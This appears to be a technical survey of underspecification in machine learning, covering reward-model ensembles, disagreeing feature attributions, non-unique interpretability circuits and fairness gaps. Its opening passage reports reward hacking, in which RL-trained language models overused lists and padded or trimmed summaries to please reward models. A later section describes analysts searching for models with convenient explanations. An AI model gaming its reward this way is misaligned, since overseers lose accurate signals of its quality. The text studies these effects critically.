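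Some forms of reward hacking survived in every ensemble. The share of assistant replies in list format rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half after reinforcement learning. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Models trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less room for error. All the reward models in an ensemble gave higher scores to these changes, so averaging could not remove them. Reward models can agree even on answers far from anything in the preference data if they all extend the same pattern. For example, a slight preference for longer summaries in the data became a strong one after training.

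Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved a general version. As the number n of independently trained reward models in an ensemble grows, the result of optimising their average score approaches the result of optimising the expected score over all possible training runs, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A large ensemble solves the problem if that expected score equals the true reward, but converges to a biased reward if all the runs share a bias.

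They also criticise Bradley–Terry training because a reward model's error can grow without limit even when its loss is as low as possible. However, only errors that differ between answers to the same prompt are harmful. An error that is the same for every answer cancels, just as C(x) does, and has no effect on the trained language model.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with identical settings and found that they gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Unless training fixes the constant C(x), the models could differ this much and still rank all answers to the question identically. Comparing the models' score differences between two answers to the same prompt would be a better test of disagreement.

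Banerjee and colleagues use the disagreement to make reinforcement learning more cautious, penalising changes to the language model more heavily for answers on which the reward models disagree. In a simulation with three possible answers, ordinary optimisation left the language model worse than before in 39% of cases, compared with 0.15% for their method. They also prove that the method lowers this risk if the reward models' errors are independent and average zero. It does not protect against the overused lists, because the reward models that score them highly agree with one another, so the extra penalty is small.

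## Explaining the data: equally accurate models that give different reasons

A bank that rejects a loan application may have to say why, and a biologist who trains a model to recognise tumours usually wants to know which genes it relies on. Both can use a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. The bank treats the attribution as the reason for its decision, while the biologist treats it as a fact about cancer. The biologist's conclusion needs much more support, because other models may recognise tumours equally well from other genes.

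### Permutation importance and its range

Permutation importance is a common measure of how much a model relies on a feature. The analyst shuffles the feature's values among the examples, as Shah and colleagues did to test which coordinates a network used, and records how much the model's error rises. In the record with two identical fields, the predictor is (1 − a)x₁ + a·x₂. Shuffling x₁ replaces it with an unrelated value x₁′, so the predictor is now wrong by (1 − a)(x₁′ − x₁), and its expected squared error rises from zero to

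2(1 − a)²

As a increases from 0 to 1, the importance of x₁ falls from 2 to 0, while the importance of x₂, 2a², rises from 0 to 2. Two analysts with perfectly accurate models could therefore disagree completely about which field is essential and which is useless.

The measure varies so much because shuffling one field creates records in which the two fields differ, and the objective does not constrain the predictor on such records. For every a, shuffling both fields together, so that they stay equal, raises the error by 2, and shuffling x₁ only among records with the same x₂ leaves the error unchanged. We can tell from the data that the pair matters and that neither field adds information once the other is known, but not how much of the pair's importance to assign to each field.

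Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose reporting the whole range. They define a model's reliance on a feature, or on a group of features, as a ratio:

MR(f) = (expected loss with the feature shuffled) / (ordinary expected loss)

A model reliance (MR) of 1 means the model does not rely on the variable, and an MR of 2 means that shuffling the variable doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the interval from the lowest to the highest MR among the near-optimal models.

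The ratio is undefined when the ordinary loss is zero, so suppose the labels in the two-field example contain noise with variance 0.5. Every predictor whose weights add to 1 then has an error of 0.5, and its reliance on x₁ is 1 + 4(1 − a)². If the model class allows only values of a between 0 and 1, the range is 1 to 5. If it allows any a, the range has no upper limit. A reported range therefore means little unless the analyst also states the model class and the tolerance.

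Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. They could not inspect the tool, but they had its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. They fitted flexible models to those scores and calculated how much any accurate imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion follows only if at least one accurate imitation relies on those features as much as COMPAS does, but it doesn't require knowing the tool's formula.

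### One penalty setting, two lists of genes

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel found in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022) that near-optimal models can give inconsistent and even contradictory explanations in practice. According to Ley, Tang and colleagues in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023), Brunet and colleagues also found that disagreement between the models' predictions is not a reliable sign of disagreement between their explanations. So even when several models make the same prediction in nearly every case, a developer still has to compare their explanations.

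Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, studied the problem in cancer genomics, training models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. Each model was a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, trained with a penalty on large weights. Bensmail tried 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the data, producing 10,000 models.

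The models' average accuracy was 98.4%, and strongly and weakly penalised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points. But the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important for the strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 splits, and never for the weakly penalised ones. The gene CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits for the strongly penalised models and in 87 for the weakly penalised ones.

A version of the two-field example shows how a penalty can do this. Let x₂ be a copy of x₁ with added noise of variance 0.01, and let training minimise the squared error plus λ(w₁² + w₂²). The second field receives 48% of the total weight when λ = 0.1 and 8% when λ = 0.001, but the expected squared error is below 0.005 in both cases. Weakening the penalty concentrates the weight on the slightly better feature instead of spreading it over features that carry similar information.

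Many genes have correlated expression levels, so the same mechanism could explain Bensmail's result. When Bensmail replaced the genes with uncorrelated combinations of them, the models no longer separated into groups with different explanations. This supports the idea but doesn't prove it, because the replacement also discarded much of the information in the data.

This kind of logistic regression has exactly one best solution for a given dataset and penalty, so retraining with new seeds would have produced the same list each time and revealed none of this.

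Researchers often average explanations over many models and report the top genes. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each averaged explanations over 100 models, using ten penalty strengths on each of ten data splits. Each researcher did this twice, once with mostly strong penalties and once with weak ones. The average accuracy of the two sets of models differed by 0.06 points. The two top-ten lists shared 6.8 genes on average, but only 2.4 after excluding 25 genes that both kinds of model reliably used. A laboratory looking for new candidate genes would therefore have studied mostly different ones depending on the range of penalties, which papers tend to treat as a technical detail.

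The data somewhat favoured the strongly penalised models, though, which were more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits. Ten of the 12 genes most characteristic of these models differed between tumour and normal tissue in the same direction at most of the hospitals and other sites that supplied samples, compared with five of 12 for the weakly penalised models. Bensmail treats models within one percentage point as equivalent, and a stricter tolerance might have favoured one list.

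### Seeds and model types

Neural networks that differ only in the random choices made in training can also have different explanations for the same prediction. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* compares pairs of near-optimal networks that predict the same class for the same input, and measures what share of their most important features overlap. On tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally shared fewer features than networks that differed only in data order or dropout. On images, the source of randomness mattered less, and agreement was about the same at every accuracy tolerance the researchers tried, so accepting only the most accurate networks would not have made the explanations more consistent.

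How much the explanations vary also depends on the type of model. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a car's action from the objects around it and identify the object responsible. They compared complete rankings of more than 40 features using Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement among them. W averaged 0.32 for 100 sets of boosted decision trees and only 0.07 for 32 graph neural networks. Agreement on the few most influential features was much higher, with a chance-corrected score of 0.6 to 0.9. Much of the disagreement must therefore concern features that barely affect the prediction, which a small change can reorder.

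The result for boosted trees on Bensmail's gene data was more reassuring. Models trained with different seeds produced nearly the same explanation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 or 0.98, depending on the attribution method.

### Matching labels is not matching models

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared explanations of predictions by four tree-based models and logistic regression on 24 datasets. It used SHAP, an attribution method that takes the difference between a model's output for one case and its average output, and divides that difference among the features. For each case on which all five models gave the same label, Thackshanaramana ranked the features by their SHAP values for each model and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of models. The correlation was below 0.5, the paper's threshold for substantial disagreement,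 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons.

Two models can give the same person the same label but very different scores. Suppose both classify a defendant as high-risk when the score exceeds 0.5, and both have an average score of 0.3. If one gives this defendant 0.51 and the other 0.99, their SHAP values must add up to 0.21 and 0.69, respectively. The SHAP values could still rank the features in the same order, but comparing the two scores would have shown that the models' assessments of this defendant are very different.

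The paper defines two models as equivalent if they give the same label for every case in the dataset, but the experiment required agreement only on the case in question. All five models agreed on 68.3% of cases. Logistic regression was less accurate, averaging 79.2% compared with 81.8% to 82.7% for the tree-based models, so it would fall outside the near-optimal set with a tolerance of one percentage point.

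These choices matter because pairs that included logistic regression accounted for much of the disagreement. Their average correlation was 0.415, compared with 0.676 for pairs of tree-based models. The paper reports substantial disagreement in 55.6% of the mixed pairs, which implies roughly one in five for pairs of tree-based models. So models of similar accuracy still disagree, but the headline figure overstates how often truly interchangeable models do. Likewise, 76.8% of pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, but a swap between third and fourth place is enough to count as a difference, and only 8% of pairs had no top-three feature in common.

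Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the class of model, based mainly on a controlled experiment. Pairs of XGBoost models (a kind of boosted trees) agreed perfectly when trained with different seeds, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369. However, as Bensmail notes, boosted trees involve no randomness unless the developer trains them on random subsets of rows or columns. With the default settings, the different seeds probably produced the same model each time, so their perfect agreement isn't evidence about the effect of randomness. In another of the paper's comparisons, pairs of neural networks disagreed substantially 34.4% of the time, even though they were the same class of model.

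The paper also states a theorem: if the true function contains any interaction between features, the explanations of tree-based and linear models must differ by an amount that more data cannot remove. A small example contradicts it. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

f(x) = 10x₁ + x₂ + 0.1·x₁x₂

A tree can represent this function exactly. The best linear approximation is 10x₁ + x₂, which has the same sign as the tree on all four possible inputs, so the two models assign the same labels. SHAP splits the interaction equally between the features, so the tree's attributions are 10x₁ + 0.05x₁x₂ and x₂ + 0.05x₁x₂, while the linear model's are 10x₁ and x₂. Both models rank the features in the same order on every input. The proof assumes that an interaction always reverses some rankings, but a weak one may not reverse any. Strong interactions can still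 produce different explanations for trees and linear models. The theorem's error does not affect the measurements.

### Rejected applicants and convenient models

US credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) discusses these reasons alongside counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different decision. Both types of explanation single out a few features, and lenders can generate them automatically, however complex the model is.

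Advice on how to obtain a better decision, which researchers call recourse, can depend heavily on the choice of model. Suppose a lender uses the two-field predictor and approves anyone with a score of at least 0, and an applicant has −1 in both fields. If the applicant changes only the first field, the increase needed is

1/(1 − a)

The required increase in the first field alone is 1 when a = 0, 2 when a = 0.5 and 10 when a = 0.9. When a = 1, no change to the first field helps. An applicant who follows advice based on one model may therefore still be rejected if the lender has since retrained. Advice to raise the quantity that both fields measure would work under all of these models, because increasing both fields by 1 always brings the score to 0.

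Thackshanaramana found a possible real case in census data on income. For 200 people who received the same prediction from both models, XGBoost's predictions were attributed mainly to marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were attributed to education, sex and age. Someone could act on advice about education but not about age. But the study compared only attributions and did not calculate what each person would have to change to get a different prediction.

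*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* warns that giving applicants more, and more varied, explanations eventually risks revealing the lender's model. In the two-field case, one piece of advice is enough to reveal it, because anyone who knows the required increase can calculate a.

An analyst can also deliberately search through many defensible models for one with a convenient explanation, as Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) describe in *X-Hacking*. A company might do this to claim that a protected characteristic played little part in its decisions. The researchers tested the idea on 23 datasets. They started from a standard random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and looked for a more accurate model in which the forest's most important feature was not among the top three.

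An ordinary automated search that ignored explanations ran for an hour on each dataset. It found no such model on about a third of the datasets, but on about another third, nearly all the more accurate models qualified. A search that also tried to reduce the feature's importance succeeded within an hour on 15 datasets, and in under six minutes on 14 of those. The random forest used default settings, so a model that beats it may still be much less accurate than the best available. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this in practice.

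In their simulations, they could reverse a feature's apparent effect without losing accuracy only when other features carried the same information. They suggest that a reviewer with access to the data could run a similar search and see where the feature's published importance falls among the results. If it falls at the extreme end, the reviewer would have reason to ask how the analyst chose the model.

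### Range, consensus, average or the deployed model

For a claim about the world, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number, and a narrow range can be enough to answer the question. In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx and colleagues (2022) construct a set of explanations that contains the true model's explanation with high probability. Spieker and colleagues similarly argue for asking what reasons a good model could have for a prediction, instead of why one particular model made it.

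The ends of the range are hard to find. Fisher and colleagues give methods for finding them in linear models and some more flexible ones, but leave neural networks as an open problem. Retraining gives only a sample of the possible models, and colour experiments by Scimeca and colleagues showed that training with ordinary random seeds can miss whole families of solutions. The spread across seeds, such as the standard deviation that *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* recommends reporting, is therefore best read as a minimum for the full spread.

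Another approach keeps only what all good models agree on. Bensmail describes a method by Laberge and colleagues that ranks one feature above another only if every model within the tolerance does, and otherwise leaves the pair unranked. This avoids unsupported claims. However, a cruder version that keeps only the features every good model uses can discard the most useful information. In the two-field example, one perfect predictor ignores x₁ and another ignores x₂, so this rule would drop both fields, although together they determine the label.

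Bensmail observed a similar loss in the gene data. Keeping only genes that were in the top 50 for at least 70% of a researcher's models left 24 genes. This excluded all 11 genes that were found reliably only in the most strongly penalised models.

Combining the outputs of several networks into an ensemble can make explanations more consistent. Ley and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, varying only the starting weights, and found that explanations from separate ensembles agreed more than those from single networks. They also enlarged the ensembles with little extra computation, either by making small random changes to the trained networks' weights or by taking more networks from low-loss paths between trained ones. For the same number of trained networks, these methods improved agreement by up to five times as much as simple ensembling.

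An explanation can be consistent in this way even if the data do not support it. As with reward models, averaging reduces the differences between runs but not a bias they share. In the two-field example, gradient descent from small starting weights gives values of a centred on 0.5 or 0.99, depending on the second field's units. Two laboratories that used different units could therefore each get a very stable explanation from a large ensemble and still contradict each other.

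If someone uses the ensemble to make predictions, its explanation describes a real model whose accuracy the developers can test. An average of separate models' explanations, however, may describe none of them. For 43 of Bensmail's 50 simulated researchers, the averaged list combined the genes of strongly and weakly penalised models more fully than any model that researcher had trained.

Bensmail also rebuilt a published procedure for predicting which tumours resist radiation and trained it on 20 resamples of 915 tumours. The model that best matched the averaged list of 50 genes had 23 of them in its own top 50, and no gene on the list was in the top 50 of all 20 models. The models were trained on different sets of patients, and their AUC ranged from 0.745 to 0.883, so sampling error probably explains part of the variation.

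Finally, one can hold that an explanation need only describe the deployed model, which is right when the question is why a decision was made. One particular model rejected the applicant, so an auditor who asks whether it used age needs an answer about that model. An equally accurate model that ignores age does not excuse the lender, though it shows that the lender could have managed without using age. For recourse, the position holds only if the lender keeps the same model or promises to honour its advice after retraining. The position does not support a claim about which genes matter in cancer, because a biologist making that claim needs evidence from many good models or an experiment on the genes themselves.

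## Explaining one model: several accounts that fit the same behaviour

Even for a single deployed model, several explanations can pass the same tests. Gradient-based explanations are the simplest case, because a few lines of algebra show how much they can change while every prediction stays the same.

### Adding the same function to every logit

A neural network classifier usually computes a score fᵢ(x) for each class i, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

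pᵢ(x) = e^(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ(x))

For an image x, the gradient ∇fᵢ(x) gives how fast the logit fᵢ changes with each pixel. Many explanation methods highlight the pixels where this gradient is large and treat them as important.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out a problem with this. Take any smooth function g(x) and add it to every logit. The probabilities become

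e^(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ + g) = (e^g · e^(fᵢ)) / (e^g · Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)) = pᵢ

so nothing changes, on any input. The usual training loss, −log pᵢ for the correct class i, stays the same too. But the gradient of each logit is now ∇fᵢ(x) + ∇g(x), and g was arbitrary. Preference data leave the same freedom in a reward model, where C(x) plays the role of g(x).

Suppose an image has two pixels and the logits of two classes are f₁ = 3x₁ and f₂ = x₁. The probability of class 1 is then σ(2x₁), which depends only on the first pixel. The gradient of f₁ is (3, 0), which attributes the logit entirely to that pixel. Adding g = 5x₂ to both logits leaves the probability unchanged but changes the gradient of f₁ to (3, 5), which makes the second pixel look more important than the first.

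Taking the gradient of a difference between logits repairs this. In the example, f₁ − f₂ equals 2x₁ with or without g, so its gradient is always (2, 0). Gradients of probabilities work as well, because

∇pᵢ = pᵢ(∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ)

and the probabilities add up to 1, so an extra ∇g in every term cancels. The gradient of the loss is safe for the same reason.

These gradients are properties of the predictor, but they can still differ greatly between almost identical predictors. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid wave, ε·sin(mx), to the loss. This changes the loss by at most ε and its slope by up to mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while its slope can change by up to 10.

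Ordinary training does not seem to produce such wild gradients, and logit gradients often highlight recognisable parts of an object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier's logits also form a rough model of what images of each class look like. To test this, they trained networks on photographs in 100 categories and pushed this implicit model towards the real images or away from them. They then deleted the pixels that each network's gradients marked as least relevant. Gradients from the networks with the better implicit model were best at finding pixels that did not matter, even when used to explain the ordinary network, whose own gradients did worse. A gradient map can therefore be informative about images in general but explain its own network poorly. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to explain classifiers.

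### Directions that lead away from the data

Training determines only part of a model's gradient. In the record with two identical fields, the predictor's gradient is (1 − a, a). The data fix the slope along the line x₁ = x₂ but don't determine the value of a. Raising the first field by 1 and lowering the second by 1 changes the output by 1 − 2a, which could therefore be any number.

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a real network's gradient lies along the data. They produced handwritten digits of 1,024 pixels using a generator with ten adjustable numbers, so they knew the ten directions in which each image could change slightly and remain a plausible digit. They then divided the length of the gradient's projection onto those directions by the gradient's full length. A random direction would score about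 √(10/1,024), or 0.1, while the gradients of a standard classifier averaged 0.31. The square of 0.31 is about 0.1, so about 90% of the gradient's squared length lay outside those ten directions.

The part of the gradient that does not lie along the data looks like unrelated spots. In a user study, participants judged the part along the data to be more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons, and never chose the other part.

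Bordt and colleagues prove that even a classifier with no test error can have gradients that lie entirely along the data for almost half of all inputs and entirely perpendicular to it for almost another half. In their experiments, the gradients' alignment with the data rose early in training, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Training on deliberately perturbed images raised the average alignment from 0.31 to 0.68. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports a related effect in digit images with an irrelevant letter "A" added. Networks trained to resist perturbations were less sensitive than standard networks to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit.

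Bordt and colleagues argue that an attribution must lie along the data to count as an explanation. The two-field example suggests a limit to this advice. The gradient lies entirely along the data when a = 0.5, but the robust predictor is the one with a = 0, whose score is only 0.71. Someone worried that the second field will fail needs to know a, which only the slope away from the data reveals. The part of a gradient that points away from the data describes how the model would treat unusual images, though it is useless for describing how the model treats ordinary ones. The same freedom lets someone change a network's explanations without changing its predictions on real data.

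### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

Gradients describe how the output responds to the input but reveal little about the calculation in between. Mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, studies that calculation by looking for an algorithm a person can follow and the parts of the network that carry it out.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's own criteria lead to a single answer. They trained very small networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, so that a computer could check the candidate explanations exhaustively. Their main example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, including

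(x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂)

(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₁)

Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR perfectly. They counted 56 formulas for XOR within the depth they allowed. These formulas agree on all four inputs but have different intermediate steps.

One common strategy is to find the relevant part of the network first and interpret it afterwards. Researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that reproduces the behaviour on its own. They judge it by its circuit error:

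1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give the same answer)

In the XOR network, 85 different circuits had an error of zero.

The next step is to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the cutoff between false and true is set between 0 and 1, and AND if it is set between 1 and 2. A labelling is valid if the gates fit together through the whole circuit and give XOR at the end. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 valid labellings each, or about 45,500 in total.

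The opposite strategy is to start from an algorithm and search the network for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. Researchers test each candidate with an interchange intervention. Suppose the algorithm is the first formula, and the hypothesis is that a certain neuron holds x₁ AND x₂. They run the network on (1, 1) and record the neuron's activation, then run it on (0, 1) with the recorded value written into the neuron. In the formula, changing the AND step from 0 to 1 changes the answer from 1 to 0. If the network's answer also becomes 0, the hypothesis passes the test. Interchange accuracy is the share of such tests that a hypothesis passes. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the XOR network and found that both fitted, with 159 perfectly accurate placements between them.

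Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit.

These totals overstate the number of competing explanations, because two circuits are counted separately even if they differ by only one unimportant connection. Two algorithms with different intermediate steps both passed every interchange test in the same network, which is stronger evidence of competing explanations.

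### Training, criteria and sampling noise

The network in the XOR result was already trained and stayed the same throughout, so the result is not an example of underspecification in training. Disagreement between explanations can have at least three causes, each with its own remedy.

| Cause | What stays fixed | What varies | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training objective leaves models open | Data and pipeline | The trained model | Data or constraints that separate the models |
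| The criteria leave explanations open | The model | The explanations that pass | Stricter criteria or further tests |
| The method samples at random | The model and the definition of the explanation | Random draws in the calculation | More samples |

The attribution method SHAP illustrates the difference between open criteria and sampling noise. SHAP measures a feature's contribution by comparing the model's output with and without that feature, averaging over the possible sets of other features. A model cannot run with a feature missing, so the analyst has to decide what to substitute for it.

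In the two-field example, with both fields averaging zero, the SHAP values depend on how the analyst handles a missing field. If the analyst fills it with a value from a random record, the credits are (1 − a)x₁ and a·x₂. If the analyst uses only records that match the known field, either field alone gives the full prediction and the other adds nothing, so each receives half the credit for every a. The model is the same in both calculations, but the first describes its formula and the second describes the information in the fields. Once the analyst has chosen a method, the exact SHAP values are unique.

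Calculating SHAP values exactly is usually too slow. With 16 features, the calculation for each feature covers 32,768 sets of the other features, and each set needs an average over background records, which supply values for the features left out. Software therefore estimates the values by sampling. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran the same calculation five times for the same model and the same person, each time with a new sample of 100 background records. On a credit dataset of 45,000 people, two runs on a neural network gave different leading features in 42.9% of comparisons. On two much smaller datasets, the usual leading feature ranked first about 96% of the time.

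Hwang and colleagues also compared this noise with the effect of retraining the model. Retraining generally had the larger effect on the small datasets, and rerunning SHAP had the larger effect on the large ones. An auditor who sees two different explanations of a credit decision may therefore attribute the difference to the model when it comes from the explanation software.

Much of this noise comes from features with nearly equal SHAP values. Suppose two features' true values differ by 0.01, and the estimated difference has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. One run puts them in the wrong order 16% of the time, and two runs disagree 27% of the time. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so taking 16 times as many would cut it to a quarter and almost eliminate such reversals.

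Stable results can still be inaccurate. Replacing the background records with a few cluster averages makes repeated runs agree closely, but on the credit data, between 78% and 90% of the resulting top-three lists differed substantially from those calculated with the full background. The averages describe a different population, so this shortcut removes the noise by changing the quantity being calculated.

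### Do toy networks exaggerate the problem?

The XOR network may allow unusually many explanations because it has only four possible inputs and more neurons than it needs. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers that reproduced its answers. Attaching any of these to the untouched earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the circuit was not unique even in a network with over 100,000 connections.

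*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that language models typically have several circuits for the same task, and that these circuits share few connections. The proof assumes that each connection adds a roughly fixed amount to the evidence for an answer. Forty connections have about a trillion subsets, so some subsets must have nearly equal totals. If the evidence favours one answer by a clear margin, subsets with nearly equal totals produce the same answer.

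Many different sets of parts can each be enough to produce a model's answer, even when the mechanism is not in doubt. Suppose 12 neurons each add 1 unit of evidence and the model changes its answer at 4 units. Any four neurons are then enough to change the answer, which gives 495 smallest sufficient groups, some with no neurons in common. Yet one short description covers them all: the model adds up the evidence and compares it with a threshold.

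In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

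In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how analysts' choices affect explanations of how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mahale ran a standard circuit-finding tool under thousands of combinations of published settings, 7,561 of which produced a circuit. Half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% or less of their connections. Mahale then converted each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the next most common attributed it to the late layers.

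Mahale also found that the circuits hardly agreed in their behaviour (κ = 0.015), which counts against the view that they are versions of one mechanism. But a third of them contained only ten of the model's 32,491 connections each, and circuits that small may capture different fragments of the same process. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27%, which is still high for a question as basic as where in the model the behaviour takes place. The studies are compatible because Makou and colleagues used one extraction method throughout, whereas Mahale varied the method and the measure of success. The evidence so far suggests that non-uniqueness also occurs in real language models, though the enormous counts from toy networks do not show how serious it is in these models.

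The explanation also depends on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits built from large components recur across examples of a task but also appear in unrelated tasks, while circuits built from single neurons are specific to a task but vary from one example to the next.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Explanatory pluralists see nothing wrong with having several explanations of the same behaviour. Classical mechanics has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Descriptions at different levels of detail can also be compatible. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but they held the goal and the level of detail fixed, so their explanations contradict one another about what happens inside the network.

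A pragmatist would reply that an explanation only has to help people predict and control the model. This is a good answer as long as the competing explanations imply the same results for everything the user plans to do, but it fails if, say, an engineer wants to remove a behaviour that two separate pathways can each produce. An explanation that names one pathway correctly identifies a sufficient cause, but the behaviour remains after that pathway is removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, in which several explanations fit the observed outputs equally well.

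Stricter criteria can reduce the number of explanations, but Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuits still left more than one. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a different account. Simplicity cannot decide between equally simple circuits, such as two one-neuron circuits when either of two identical neurons would be enough. Méloux and colleagues think it more promising to require an explanation to account for the whole network and justify whatever it leaves out. For the identical neurons, this would rule out both one-neuron circuits in favour of the statement that either neuron is enough.

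More varied interventions help for the same reason. Switching off each neuron separately and then both together reveals the redundancy. The choice of intervention can still mislead, as Yavuz (2026) found in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. However, replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other cities changed almost nothing, because the neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any of the answers. By the usual standard, the first result would have been enough to count these neurons as part of the explanation for how the model selects a particular answer, such as Paris.

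Yavuz then used questions with an intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" Across three language models, copying the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the country made the model prefer the intermediate answer, in this case France, in 28 of 32 tests. Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its original answer and in 4 of the 13 where it had been surer, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, as in the example with 12 units of evidence, so the separate subsets need not represent separate mechanisms.

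Even if a network does implement one particular algorithm, as realists hold, researchers cannot know that they have found it while the evidence fits another one equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which alternatives they considered and how they measured error. If several explanations fit equally well, they would report all of them.

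The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found that a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people. Interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Running the same method on 20 randomised networks is a check that takes little compute. The chance that the real network scores higher than all 20 by luck is 1 in 21, just under 5%. This guards against explanations that fit random networks just as well, but it cannot show which of two explanations is right if both score higher on the real network than on all the random ones.

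Current practice falls short of these standards. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences, and found that only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. For explanations that companies submit to regulators, Mahale proposes accepting a claim only if a large majority of defensible analyses lead to it. The loosest version of this rule requires 80%, but only 41% of analyses led to the most common claim about GPT-2 small.

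## Fairness between groups: equal accuracy, unequal gaps

Two lenders may each use a model that classifies 90% of applicants correctly. One model's mistakes are spread evenly across the population, while the other's error rate is much higher for a minority. The standard objective gives both models the same score because it counts mistakes regardless of whom they affect. A group gap is a difference between groups of people in error rate or another measure of performance.

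### One average, many gaps

Suppose group A makes up 90% of applicants and group B the other 10%. If the model's error rates for the two groups are e_A and e_B, its overall error rate is

0.9·e_A + 0.1·e_B

Many pairs of group error rates give the same total:

| Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| 11.1% | 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 8% | 28% | 10% |
| 5% | 55% | 10% |

Each point of accuracy gained in A makes up for nine points lost in B, so average error gives no basis for choosing between the rows. The smaller a group is, the more its error rate can vary without much effect on the average. If developers ignore differences of 0.1 points in overall error, B's error rate can change by one point while A's stays the same. For a group that makes up 1% of applicants, it can change by ten points.

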